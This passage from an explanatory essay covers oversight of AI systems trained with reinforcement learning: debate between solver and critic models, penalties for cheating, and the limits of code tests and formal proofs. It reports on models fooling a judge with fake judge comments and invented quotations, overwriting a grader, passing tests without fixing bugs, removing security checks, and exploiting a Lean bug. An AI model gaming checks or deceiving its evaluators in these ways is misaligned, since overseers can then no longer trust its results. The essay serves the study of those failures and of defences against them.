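In a British prize court, a merchant could contest a captor's claim, and crews that wanted a share had reason to dispute each other's claims. *Debate* gives an AI judge similar help. One model solves a problem, a second criticises the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the two models' rewards add up to 1, so the critic gains whatever the solver loses.

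The researchers trained one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family in both roles, using competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave eight separate verdicts on each solution and did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

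With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The gain was modest, but accuracy also did not fall afterwards, which matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

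Letting the solver reply to the critic could partly make up for a weaker judge. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, debate with this extra round was almost as accurate as ordinary debate with the full judge.

But critics can fool judges too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this is likely unless the rules restrict the players. They prevented it by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, but that left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis.

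The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. Early trials with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. In a separate test, the critic improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Debate takes more training steps, and only half of each batch trains the solver.

Prize courts had an advantage over these debates because a merchant could bring papers showing that the cargo was his. The solver and critic are the same model and know the same things. If neither recognises a mistake, the judge won't hear about it. Debate is the best-tested option for tasks where a developer cannot check the answers, but it still needs testing on the open-ended tasks where people most want to use it.

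### Punishment afterwards

Soviet courts jailed most of the managers they convicted in 1946–47, yet managers kept padding their reports in the following years. Deterrence works even less well on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

A penalty applied during training can reduce cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that learned to overwrite the program that graded it, and cheated in 99.9% of its attempts. Researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied its shortcuts, then reduced the credit for answers that showed the pattern. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern while the model wrote its answers, without changing its training, reduced cheating only to 72.3%.

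If developers discover the cheating later, they can keep it out of the next model's training data. In the experiment where two Qwen models learned to cheat from worked examples, the researchers prevented this by keeping only examples that truly solved the task. Developers can also return to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it, whereas a court can only remove a dishonest manager.

### Do code tests and formal proofs escape these problems?

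One objection is that the historical comparison applies only to vague or human checks, because persuasion cannot change whether a program passes its tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes formal proof software as "a sound, deterministic verifier", and Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's argument that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

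Test results are exact, but they may not measure whether the code is correct. Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. AI models tried to write changes that passed each task's tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran these changes beside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. In 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's version behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described, which is stronger evidence of a real error.

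The attackers had seen the tests and part of the correct fix, which makes cheating easier. But wrong programs have also passed tests and later become training material. Among the 873 programs Rajan rechecked, an AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) wrong, and estimates from other reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. One program detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in its own table. Another removed security checks from a login system.

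Adding tests can also lead to correct programs being rejected. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the correct fix. Each new test therefore needs to be run on a known correct program as well as on the exploit. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong programs in the same training set.

Formal proofs have a different gap, because someone has to translate the original problem into Lean and the translation can be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched 13 versions of five collections of these translations and found 4,833 possible defects, 398 of which they could prove by machine. Many versions overlap, so these numbers do not give an error rate.

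Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when working with whole numbers that cannot be negative, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. Other statements leave out a condition or part of the question. The AI system Aristotle found a very short proof of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection, but the version it proved was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

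The proof software can also have bugs. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on a bug in Lean that let a command report success without a complete proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Faulty statements can make a model look worse as well as better. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

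The objection is still partly right about proofs. If the statement is correct and the proof-checking software is sound, a policy can try millions of times without getting a wrong proof accepted, a guarantee that code tests don't offer. For proofs, people therefore need to check only the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and only once, before training begins.
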